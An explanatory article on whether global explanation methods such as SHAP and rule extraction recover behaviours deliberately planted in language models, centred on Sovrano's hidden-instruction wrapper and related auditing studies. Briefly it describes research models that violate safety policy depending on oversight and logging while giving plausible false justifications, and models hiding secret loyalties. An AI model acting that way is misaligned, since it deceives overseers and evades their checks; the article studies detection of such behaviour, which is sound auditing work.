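# Whether global explanation methods detect behaviours deliberately implanted in language models

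## What global explanations are and why behaviours are implanted to test them

A global explanation describes how an AI model behaves over a whole set of inputs, rather than explaining a single output. It is usually a ranking of the most influential input features or a list of if-then rules. Auditors want global explanations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can predict what a model will do, or when, by reading its billions of numerical parameters. For the same reason, it is hard to check whether an explanation is right. Some researchers therefore implant a behaviour whose rule they know, then test whether an explanation method recovers that rule.

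In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Sovrano (2025) gave a model a hidden instruction to write several paragraphs about topics that are rare and pleasant. Every topic has scores from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, including how common it is and how positively people write about it online. The instruction applies if a topic scores 2 or less for commonality and 3 or more for positivity. The user types only "Explain" and a topic, and sees neither the instruction nor the scores. A little-known vaccination scheme that scores 2 for commonality and 4 for positivity would trigger the instruction. Air pollution does not, because it scores 5 for commonality.

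Now give an auditor a few thousand topics with their scores and answers, but not the instruction, and ask what drives the length of the answers. A correct feature ranking would put commonality and positivity above the other nine properties. A correct rule would read:

*If commonality ≤ 0.5 and positivity > 0.5, the answer gets longer.*

(Sovrano divides the scores by five, so 0.5 falls halfway between a 2 and a 3.)

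The ranking does not show how the two properties combine, in which direction each one acts, or where the cut-offs lie. The same two properties could rank highest if the long answers went to topics that are rare *or* pleasant, or to topics that are common and grim. An auditor who wants to predict the length of the next answer needs the rule, but a rule contains more claims than a ranking, so it can be wrong in more ways.

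### Kinds of explanation

An auditor who asks why the model wrote four paragraphs about one vaccination scheme wants a local explanation, which accounts for a single output. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), research on language models leans towards local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect. But a true local explanation can still be of little help to the auditor, because she learns why this answer is long but not which other topics get the same treatment. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that one can aggregate many local explanations into a global estimate of which features matter.

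The rankings come from feature attribution, a family of methods that give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. For a text classifier, the features are usually words. In Sovrano's study, they are the eleven topic scores, and the method is SHAP, which takes its formula from game theory.

Rule extraction summarises a model's behaviour as if-then rules. It normally uses a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree that imitates how the complex model maps inputs to outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the complex model the "teacher". The surrogate is trained on the teacher's outputs rather than the correct answers, so a good surrogate also copies the teacher's mistakes. This is intended, because the auditor wants to know what the model actually does. RuleFit and RuleSHAP, two of the extraction methods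 Sovrano uses, both collect their candidate rules from many small trees.

Methods also differ in how much access they need. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its internals, such as gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each part of the input. SHAP, as Sovrano uses it, and the rule extractors are black-box methods, so they work on models such as GPT-4o, whose parameters are not public. However, a rule extracted from a surrogate describes a pattern in the model's behaviour, and the mechanism that produces the pattern may be very different from the rule.

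### Why an explanation of an ordinary model is hard to check

An ordinary model has no written rule to compare the explanation against, because its behaviour came from training. There may be no compact rule that describes the behaviour.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, by looking at the explanation. People can judge only its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. If they understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation.

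Measuring whether people perform better with an explanation doesn't show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn when to trust the model, and their results improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. In their more worrying example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons. They suggest that this combination of convincing and false may be the worst possible.

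*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a convincing false explanation. A model decides whether to violate a safety policy based on how much oversight there is, whether logging is on, and how high the estimated risk is. The researchers train it to justify its decision by citing three other fields. On one input it answers yes and explains that the user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the user's trust score is low. All three statements are true of that input, but none affects the decision. A reader who doesn't know the rule may well find this explanation more plausible than the true one.

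Automatic measures of faithfulness avoid human judgement, but they conflict with one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three established measures for local explanations can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One of the three, sufficiency, measures whether the model keeps its prediction when it is given only the words identified in the explanation. Another is comprehensiveness, which measures whether deleting those words makes the model lose its prediction.

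A made-up case shows how they conflict. A spam filter flags a message that contains both "free" and "prize", or both "urgent" and "password". One message contains all four words. Explanation A lists "free" and "prize", and explanation B lists "free" and "urgent".

| Test | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the named words | still flagged (good) | no longer flagged (bad) |
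| Delete the named words | still flagged (bad) | no longer flagged (good) |

Both tests are reasonable, and neither error is a bug in the measure. The two scores disagree, and only someone who knows the filter's rule can see that each explanation captures a different part of it.

Explanation methods can also give conflicting results. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common attribution methods on the same film review and the same classifier. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier had attached a sentiment to actors' names would have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

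A more basic problem is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this argument about every method that works from inputs and outputs. It also lists methods that return plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. In the running example, suppose that nearly every rare topic in the auditor's sample is also technically complicated. Then "rare and pleasant" and "complicated and pleasant" pick out almost the same long answers. A surrogate that uses the wrong rule imitates the model about as well as one that uses the right rule, so a close imitation does not prove that the rule is correct.

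### What implanting a behaviour adds

All of these difficulties arise because ground truth explanations "are not practically observable", as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) puts it. Implanting a behaviour provides a ground truth for that behaviour. Researchers choose a rule, give it to the model by instruction or training, run the explanation method without access to the rule, and compare the resulting explanation with the rule. In the running example, the rule is one line long, and an explanation of answer length that leaves out commonality has missed part of the behaviour, however sensible it sounds. If the explanation offers "complicated and pleasant" instead, comparing it with the rule reveals a mistake that the data alone would not reveal.

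An implanted rule can serve as an answer key only if the model follows it. Otherwise an explanation method could fail because there was nothing to find. Bastings and colleagues use two checks. They insert made-up tokens into texts so that the tokens alone determine the correct label, and train a classifier on a mixture of these texts and ordinary ones. That classifier should score close to 100% on new texts with inserted tokens, and a classifier trained without the tokens should do no better than chance on them. The classifiers trained with the tokens scored at least 99.7%, and those trained without them scored 50%. So the first group did use the tokens, and nothing else in those texts would have let them find the label.

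Tests with planted rules have two limits. First, the list of planted rules leaves out the many habits a language model already has. If a method reports a rule that isn't on the list, it may be a false alarm or a true description of something the model already did. Second, planted rules are short and exact, and Sovrano describes them as simpler than many real-world cases. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle under such favourable conditions are unlikely to cope with a real audit. On this view, failure on a planted rule is more informative than success. That seems mostly right, though planted rules also switch on abruptly at a threshold, while a natural habit might grow gradually. A method could in principle be better at detecting gradual trends than abrupt changes.

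### Three different questions

"Did the explanation find the behaviour?" can mean three things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

**Does it name the right features?** In the running example, the right features are commonality and positivity. Zhong and colleagues score this separately by comparing the input fields that a proposed rule mentions with those that the true rule uses. Naming the fields takes far less information than recovering the whole rule. The largest decision trees they plant test only four fields but have fifteen branching points, whose cut-offs can differ.

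**Does the explanation state the right rule?** The rule "if commonality ≤ 0.5, the answer gets longer" has one correct feature and the correct cut-off, but wrongly predicts long answers for rare, grim topics. The rule "if commonality ≤ 0.5 and positivity > 0.7, the answer gets longer" has both correct features, but misses topics with a middling positivity score of 3, which Sovrano's instruction includes. A ranking states no rule, so this question doesn't apply to it.

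Someone who does not know which cue a model relies on may miss it even with an explanation method. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. If a colleague has warned her about tags, she can pull up images that have one and check whether the attribution method highlights it. Without the warning, she may look only at images that have no tag, or look at tagged images without thinking to check the tag. To study the difference, Adebayo and colleagues told one group of participants about possible false cues, told another group nothing, and asked everyone whether they would recommend the model for use.

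Researchers who score a method already know which behaviour was implanted, so they can search the output for a match. Rule extraction in Sovrano's study produces hundreds or thousands of rules per model, and an auditor without that knowledge would have to recognise the important one among them.

### Who has run such tests

Bastings and colleagues planted their tokens in BERT and LSTM text classifiers, using film reviews and Wikipedia comments. Adebayo and colleagues worked with image models for hand and knee X-rays and for dog breeds. Sovrano instructed five language models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) and had them explain topics in climate action, health and gender equality. Zhong and colleagues trained hidden decision trees into 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026)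 built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked. In the newest test, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) gave rules about code words such as "velvet" and "cobalt" to decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Of these studies, only Sovrano's compares global feature rankings with rule extraction on the same planted behaviours.

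## How a behaviour with a known rule is implanted

Implanting a behaviour requires making the model act on a chosen rule and checking that it does. Bastings and colleagues developed a way to do both for text classifiers in 2021. Sovrano's later method for chatbots needs no training and is much easier to apply, but it gives less assurance that the model follows the rule.

### Planting shortcuts in a text classifier

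A shortcut is a rule that a classifier picks up from its training data and that stops working when the data change slightly. Bastings and colleagues cite classifiers of film reviews that learned to ignore most of the review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want an attribution method to highlight that rating. To find out which methods can do this, they plant shortcuts of their own:

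1. Choose a type of shortcut and the tokens (words or pieces of words) that will carry it.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label to whatever the shortcut dictates. These texts make the dataset 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train two models of the same design, one on the original data and one on the mixture.
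4. Run the two accuracy checks described earlier on the new test set, to confirm that the second model relies on the shortcut.
5. Have each attribution method rank the tokens in every test text.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The planted texts barely affect the model's ordinary work. On unmodified test data, average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Bastings and colleagues test three types of shortcut. All three use made-up tokens, here called A, B and C, that appear nowhere in the original data. In the single-token shortcut, A makes a review negative and B makes it positive. In the token-in-context shortcut, A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text. In the ordered-pair shortcut, the review is negative if A comes before B and positive if B comes first.

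The two-token versions are closer to "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing by itself and the order matters. For these versions, the researchers also insert a single token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model can't treat a strange token alone as a sign that the shortcut applies.

The rankings are scored on precision and mean rank. Precision is the fraction of the top *k* tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If A and B are planted and the top two tokens are B and "dull", precision is 1/2. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so the best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

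### Which methods found the shortcuts

The study compares four attribution methods. The gradient method measures how much the output changes when a token's numerical representation changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this sensitivity by the representation. Integrated gradients averages the sensitivity along a path from a neutral baseline to the real text. LIME hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

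The table gives precision for one good configuration of each method. Each range covers three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
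| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The best method for BERT is a poor choice for the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. A method's success on an easy shortcut is also a poor guide to its success on a harder one. In the LSTM, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews. Its mean rank there was 212, compared with 161 for a random ordering of the tokens, so it often ranked one of the two tokens near the very bottom.

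Small choices in the set-up matter as much as the choice of method. A gradient contains one value for each number in a token's representation, and these values must be combined into a single score. The version that worked for BERT uses the gradient's length, which is the square root of the summed squares. Some earlier work used the average instead. For a gradient of (3, −3), the length is about 4.2, but the average is 0 because the values cancel. With averaging, precision for BERT dropped to between 0.34 and 0.46. A developer who knew only that "gradients" work well for BERT could easily have used the wrong version.

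These numbers come from a single training run per model, so small differences between methods don't mean much. A ranking also contains no rule, so a method can have perfect precision on the ordered pair without showing that the order decides the label.

### Planting a rule in a chatbot without training it

This protocol needs a model that researchers can retrain and a task with one correct label per text. Chatbots write free text, and many are closed. The gradient method can be used on text generators, as Google does in a tutorial for its interpretability tool, but it needs access to the model's internals. Sovrano also uses a different kind of trigger, a property of the topic, such as how common it is. No word in "Explain air pollution" states that property.

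Sovrano therefore keeps the rule outside the model, in a small Python program called a wrapper. The model has already scored every topic on the eleven properties. When a question comes in, the wrapper looks up the topic's scores and checks whether they meet a condition. If they do, it adds a system instruction, which is text that a chatbot's operator supplies and the user normally doesn't see, before the model answers. The model's parameters don't change. Sovrano also sets the sampling temperature to 0 to minimise random variation in the wording.

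Each model's own scores for a topic determine whether the instruction applies, so the same topic may trigger it in GPT-4o but not in Llama. These scores don't have to be accurate. If a model wrongly scores a famous vaccination campaign as obscure, the wrapper treats the campaign as obscure, and the planted rule still holds for the recorded score.

Sovrano uses three templates, called b1, b2 and b3, which get harder to describe with simple rules.

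Template b1 is univariate, meaning that it depends on one property, in this case the topic's commonality score. If the topic scores 4 or less, the instruction is to write one short sentence, and if it scores 5, at least three long paragraphs. "Age and Gender Parity Measures" has a commonality of 2 and gets a single sentence, while air pollution gets the long paragraphs. Every topic receives an instruction under b1, so the contrast is between two planted behaviours rather than between planted and normal behaviour.

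Template b2 contains the rule used as the running example, under which the model must write several paragraphs if commonality is 2 or less and positivity is 3 or more. This rule is conjunctive, meaning that it joins conditions with "and". Rare topics, which got short responses under b1, can now get long ones. Under a second instruction, the model must write subjectively and stress negative or controversial aspects, with scepticism and frustration, when positivity is 4 or more. The little-known vaccination scheme, with a commonality of 2 and a positivity of 4, would therefore get several paragraphs of sceptical, frustrated criticism.

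The paper's wording is unclear about whether this second instruction also requires low commonality. The correct rule for subjective language has two conditions if it does; otherwise the rule is just "positivity > 0.7", and part of the "conjunctive" template is univariate. Positivity alone tracks subjective language closely in all five models, which fits the one-condition reading better but doesn't rule out the other.

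Template b3 is b2 plus an instruction to use convoluted language when a topic scores 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity (how many fields it spans). Sovrano calls this trigger non-convex because the scores in between, 2 and 4, don't set it off.

No sensible person would design a chatbot this way, but the trigger is a good stress test. There is no overall trend to detect. The average of 1, 3 and 5 is 3, and so is the average of 2 and 4. If topics were spread evenly over the five scores, the linear correlation between interdisciplinarity and convoluted prose would be exactly zero. A single rule made of thresholds joined by "and" can't describe the trigger either, because such a rule covers one unbroken range of each property. The full description needs three rules:

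*If interdisciplinarity ≤ 0.3, the prose gets harder to read.*

*If interdisciplinarity > 0.5 and interdisciplinarity ≤ 0.7, the prose gets harder to read.*

*If interdisciplinarity > 0.9, the prose gets harder to read.*

### Fourteen pairs, but not fourteen separate tests

Sovrano counts recovery in planted pairs, each linking a trigger to one response score that the trigger should change. One instruction can produce several pairs. For example, an instruction to write one short sentence shortens the answer and should also make another language model, used as a judge, rate the answer as more oversimplified.

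| Response score that should change | b1 | b2 | b3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | yes | yes | yes |
| Subjectivity | no | yes | yes |
| Readability | no | no | yes |
| Information overload (judge) | yes | yes | yes |
| Oversimplification (judge) | yes | yes | yes |
| Framing effect (judge) | no | yes | yes |
| **Planted pairs** | **3** | **5** | **6** |

That makes 14 pairs, and 8 of them depend on a judge's rating. The seventh response score, sentiment, is missing from the answer key, even though an instruction to stress the negative side of pleasant topics probably lowers it.

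Five of the six pairs in b3 are reused from b2. Without these repeats, nine pairs remain, based on only four planted behaviours: length set by commonality, length set by commonality and positivity, negative framing, and convoluted prose. A method that misses the length rule in b2 will probably miss it again in b3, and may also miss the judge's scores that depend on length. The fourteen pairs therefore provide less evidence about a method than fourteen independent tests would.

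Because of the overlap, a method can also score well on the "non-convex" template without detecting a non-convex link. Only one of the template's six pairs, the link between interdisciplinarity and readability, was planted as non-convex, so a method that missed it could still recover the other five and score 0.83 out of 1. The inherited pairs aren't exact repeats, though, because convoluted prose may itself raise the ratings for information overload and oversimplification, a second cause that was absent in b2.

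### What the wrapper guarantees

Sovrano writes that the wrapper guarantees that the planted behaviours are present, but it guarantees only that the model received the instruction whenever the scores met the condition. The model could still ignore the instruction or, with one as loose as "use convoluted language", follow it only weakly.

In the smaller Llama model, Sovrano's correlation checks found almost no link between interdisciplinarity and readability. The model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have followed it in a way the readability formula didn't detect. Either way, an explanation method that reports no such rule for this model may be describing the data correctly, but it is scored as a miss against the answer key. Bastings and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they score attribution methods only after the classifier has applied the shortcut almost perfectly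 to new texts.

The language model never evaluates the trigger, because the wrapper sends it only an instruction to write several paragraphs, without the condition "commonality ≤ 2". Only the wrapper and model together follow the complete rule. This makes no difference to SHAP and rule extraction, which work from topic scores and response scores and would get the same table wherever the rule was stored. It would matter a great deal for a white-box method, because the commonality threshold isn't in the model's internals, whereas tests that train the behaviour into the weights put the rule inside the model.

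I therefore read Sovrano's setup as a test of whether a method can recover a rule from behaviour, which is also the paper's stated aim.

### The models are old

By the end of 2026, Sovrano's three GPT models and two Llama 3.1 models (with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters) are all more than two years old. Their age probably affects the planted behaviours more than the explanation methods, which take only tables of numbers as input. Newer models may follow odd instructions more faithfully, which would make the rules easier to recover, but they may also have subtler tendencies of their own that obscure the rules.

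No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer models. The closest follow-up, *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026), uses GPT-J and two small versions of Qwen2, which are no newer than the models in the original test. It implants no behaviour and instead applies RuleSHAP to existing behaviour, namely when the models get arithmetic right and when jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeed.

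Sovrano and colleagues have no planted rule to check their explanations against. Instead, they replace individual activations with a baseline value, see which answers change, and extract a rule that predicts when this happens. They found 1,749 activations that had a strong enough effect on their own. For 399 of these (23%), the rule's predictions on new inputs had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual changes.

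## Turning prompts and answers into numbers

SHAP and RuleFit need a table with one row per input and a number in every cell. A chatbot takes in and returns text, so someone has to choose the columns. Sovrano uses eleven scores that describe the topic and seven that describe the answer, so an explanation can contain only rules about those eighteen scores.

### Why words make poor columns

Attribution methods explain a number, so they need a function that turns each answer into one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call such functions scalarizers. To explain a summary, they alter parts of the source text and measure how similar the new summary is to the original one. This works for one text at a time, but across a corpus every topic has its own answer, so the auditor needs a number that means the same thing for all of them,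 such as the answer's length.

The prompts are harder to convert. In "Explain air pollution", the obvious features are the words "air" and "pollution". SHAP measures a feature's influence by removing or replacing it, but removing "pollution" leaves "Explain air", which is a different question. Most topics also have few words in common. RuleFit might find that prompts containing "pollution" get longer answers, but that rule covers only a few topics, so describing one preference for common topics would take hundreds of such rules. The number of model calls SHAP needs also grows exponentially with the number of features, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues note, and 20 words already have about a million subsets.

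Some methods build global explanations from words, at least for classifiers. *TopEx* (2023) adds up each word's SHAP values over a corpus. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, do something similar with Anchor, another attribution method. In their example, "Christmas" is one of the ten words that push a classifier most strongly towards labelling Amazon reviews of toys and games as spam.

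Such lists are noisy. Adding up the scores favours frequent words like "the", which collect many small errors, while averaging them favours words that occur only once. The standard version of Anchor took almost two days on 10,000 documents. Mor and colleagues cut this to just over an hour by optimising the code, and to minutes with further shortcuts. A better word list wouldn't reveal the trigger in the running example, because no word in the prompt means "rare and pleasant".

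### The eleven topic scores

Sovrano therefore has the audited model rate each topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, based on how the web portrays the topic. For commonality, the model has to consider how often the topic appears online and how widely people understand it, then give a score and a very short reason.

| Property | A high score means that texts about the topic… | Example of a high score |
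| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual density | contain many abstract, connected ideas | quantum mechanics |
| Technical complexity | use specialised terms and methods | blockchain |
| Commonality | are frequent and familiar to most people | smartphones |
| Social controversy | show divided opinions | gun control |
| Unambiguity | agree on what the topic means | stop signs |
| Positivity | use favourable language | medical breakthroughs |
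| Negativity | use critical language | political corruption |
| Neutrality | avoid emotional language | the chemistry of water |
| Geographical variability | differ between regions | electric vehicle adoption |
| Interdisciplinarity | span several fields | AI in healthcare |
| Time variability | change over the years | opinions on cannabis |

The model generates an opinion from its training, without searching the web. Its behaviour may depend on how it represents a topic.

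The eleven scores also overlap. A topic that scores high for positivity usually scores low for negativity, and Sovrano treats "positivity above 3" and "negativity below 3" as equivalent. The relation isn't exact, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo's positivity and negativity scores add up to 5 for child marriage (1 and 4) but 6 for the dance workout Zumba (4 and 2).

### The seven response scores

Four of the response scores are measurements:

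- **Length** is the number of characters in the answer.
- **Readability** is the Gunning fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. The formula is 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables), so a higher value means harder prose.
- **Sentiment** comes from a trained classifier and runs from negative to positive.
- **Subjectivity** comes from a second trained classifier, which estimates how likely the text is to be subjective.

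The classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a program cuts long answers into chunks and combines the results.

The other three scores come from a language model judge, which reads the answer and rates it from 1 to 5 for information overload (too much detail or complexity), oversimplification (missing nuances) and framing effect (wording that steers the reader's interpretation).

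"Age and Gender Parity Measures", one of Sovrano's example topics, shows how a prompt becomes a row of numbers:

1. The model rates the topic on all eleven properties and gives it a 2 for commonality.
2. Under template b1, this score triggers the instruction to write one short sentence.
3. The model receives "Explain Age and Gender Parity Measures" and answers with a single sentence of 26 words.
4. A program counts 176 characters. Seven of the words have three or more syllables, which is 27%, so the fog index is 0.4 × (26 + 27), or about 21. That is very high for a "short" sentence, because the formula treats a long sentence as difficult even when it is the whole answer.
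5. The two classifiers and the judge add the remaining five scores.

The explanation method receives only the eighteen numbers, not the text. In another row, air pollution has a commonality of 5 and an answer of more than 2,000 characters. The method has to detect from thousands of such rows that commonality determines answer length.

### How many topics, and where they come from

Sovrano chose the sample size with a power analysis, a calculation of how much data one needs to detect an effect of a given size. The target was an effect of 0.35, a significance level of 5% and a power of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The result was about 60 topics per property. This fits the usual approximation for a correlation of 0.35:

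$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.35)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 62$$

Each model then wrote its own topics. In a typical request, the model had to list at least 60 topics in one domain, such as climate action, that would score 2 out of 5 for commonality. Three domains, eleven properties and five scores make 165 combinations, and therefore at least 9,900 topics. Sovrano set the sampling temperature to 1 at this stage to get more varied lists.

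Many topics were near-duplicates, so a small language model converted each topic into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program discarded topics whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9 (1 means identical). This left about 4,180 topics for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10,544 for the smaller Llama model, and the other models had totals in between. Because each model has its own list, a difference in results between two models may partly reflect a difference in topics.

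These samples are far larger than 60, but the power analysis covers only whether two scores are related at all, which is fairly easy to detect. Finding the right cut-off takes more data, as does distinguishing "rare and pleasant" from "complicated and pleasant". Eleven scores with five levels each allow almost 49 million combinations, so even 10,544 topics leave nearly all of them empty. More topics of the same kind might not help much, because some combinations, such as very common topics that hardly anyone understands, may barely exist.

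### Measuring whether the behaviour is there

Before trusting any explanation, Sovrano checks that the trigger and the response score are related in the data. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, detects only straight-line trends. It would detect the link between commonality and length in b1, since length goes up once commonality is high enough, but it can miss b3's alternating trigger altogether.

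Sovrano instead uses distance correlation, introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007). Its main advantage, according to *Brownian distance covariance* (Székely and Rizzo, 2009), is that it is zero only if the two quantities are independent, so with enough data it can detect any kind of relation.

The calculation compares every topic *k* with every topic *l*. Let $a_{kl}$ be the gap between their interdisciplinarity scores and $b_{kl}$ the gap between their readability scores, both without a sign. From each $a_{kl}$, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. This gives $A_{kl}$. The same steps turn $b_{kl}$ into $B_{kl}$. Then

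$$\text{dCor} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}^2 \; \sum_{k,l} B_{kl}^2}}}$$

The value is high if topics that are far apart on one score also tend to be far apart on the other.

For example, if five topics score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for interdisciplinarity, and their answers are coded 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 (1 for convoluted prose, 0 for plain prose), Pearson's correlation is exactly 0. The products $A_{kl}B_{kl}$ sum to 1.6, and the squares of $A_{kl}$ and $B_{kl}$ sum to 30.4 and 5.76, so the distance correlation is √(1.6/√(30.4 × 5.76)), or about 0.35.

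A model that follows the b3 instruction perfectly can still score only 0.35. Székely and colleagues prove that the measure reaches 1 only for a straight-line relation, so a moderate score doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to follow the instruction.

### What the checks found

The table gives the distance correlations for b1 and b2.

| Model | Commonality and length, b1 | Positivity and subjectivity, b2 | Commonality and length, b2 | Positivity and length, b2 |
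| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The instruction to write subjectively about pleasant topics clearly worked in all five models. The results for b1 are surprisingly uneven for the simplest template. If topics were spread evenly over the five commonality scores and a model followed the instruction perfectly, its value would be about 0.74, which only GPT-4o mini reaches.

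A weak value may mean that the model mostly ignored the instruction, or that nearly all the topics fell on one side of the threshold. For example, if only 2% of topics scored 5 for commonality, with the rest spread evenly over the other scores, even perfect obedience would give a value of about 0.28. Either way, the behaviour may barely be present in the data, so a method's failure to report it is weak evidence against the method.

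Statistical significance doesn't show whether a correlation is large, because with thousands of topics even a tiny one is highly significant. Under b3, the correlation between interdisciplinarity and readability was 0.06 in the smaller Llama model and 0.85 in the larger one, and both values are highly significant.

The 0.85 is also suspicious, because it is far above the 0.35 that the alternating pattern gives when topics are spread evenly. Most likely, the topics cluster on a few scores. If every topic scored either 4 or 5, for instance, the value for a model that followed the pattern perfectly would be 1, and a simple threshold between 4 and 5 would fully describe the behaviour. The supposedly non-convex trigger may therefore have been much easier to describe in this model's data than its definition suggests.

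The checks also use only one topic score at a time, so they can't confirm that two conditions work together. Under b2, length is related to both commonality and positivity, but the same could be true if the long answers went to topics that are rare or pleasant rather than both. Subjectivity is related to the topic's negativity score (0.51 to 0.64) even though no trigger uses that score, probably because the two tone scores overlap. An explanation method could therefore report negativity as a feature, which would be plausible but wrong.

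Sovrano uses Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores, to check whether the judge-derived scores agree with the measurements. Framing effect agrees well with subjectivity (0.79), and information overload agrees moderately with length (0.60). The oversimplification score is the least convincing. Its strongest reported correlation is with subjectivity (0.36), and it rises slightly with the fog index (0.23), so the judge tends to rate harder prose as *more* oversimplified. Three of the fourteen planted pairs depend on this score.

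### Would the scores come out the same again?

A language model's answers may express a different opinion of a topic when someone asks again. Sovrano acknowledges this inconsistency and relies on a large set of topics to make real patterns stand out from random variation.

Research on language models as judges suggests that the wording of the question matters too. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that rephrasing the question can change a judge's verdict on single items even when the judge agrees with people on average. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), no wording was consistently best, and prompts that were closer in meaning didn't produce more consistent scores (the correlation was −0.11). Careful wording alone therefore probably won't make a judge's verdicts consistent.

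Unstable scores matter little for the planted topic conditions, because the wrapper and the explanation method use the same recorded scores. They would matter more to an auditor who had to rate the topics again. If a rule produces long answers for topics with a commonality of 2 or less, and the auditor gives a 3 to a topic recorded as a 2, that topic's long answer will look like an exception.

A stable score can also be wrong. *JudgeSense* gives a perfect stability score to a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings. The evidence on positivity is somewhat reassuring, at least for single words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) describes a comparison in which model and human ratings of the pleasantness of English words had a correlation above 0.9. It is less clear whether this holds for whole topics, or for a property like interdisciplinarity.

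### The trigger and the explanation use the same vocabulary

The main limit of the test is that Sovrano defines every trigger using the same eleven scores that the explanation method receives. Commonality is already one of those scores, so the experiment does not test whether the method could identify it as a property worth measuring.

This makes the search much easier. A score from 1 to 5 allows four cut-offs, so eleven scores allow only 88 single-condition rules, counting both directions. Another 3,520 rules combine one condition on each of two properties, and a computer could try them all in seconds. The planted triggers also follow the recorded scores exactly, whereas a natural habit would more likely depend on something inside the model that the scores capture only roughly.

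Now suppose that the hidden instruction is to write long, flattering answers about one company, Northwind. None of the eleven scores records a company's name. Say that 40 of 8,000 topics mention Northwind, and that 30 of those are rare and pleasant, such as "Northwind's mangrove restoration scheme". The sample contains 1,000 rare and pleasant topics in all. The closest rule might be:

*If commonality ≤ 2 and positivity ≥ 3, the answer gets longer.*

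This rule covers 30 of the 40 Northwind topics, but 97% of the topics it covers are unrelated to Northwind. An auditor who believed it would conclude that the model favours obscure good causes. If the Northwind topics were spread across all the scores, the method would probably find nothing.

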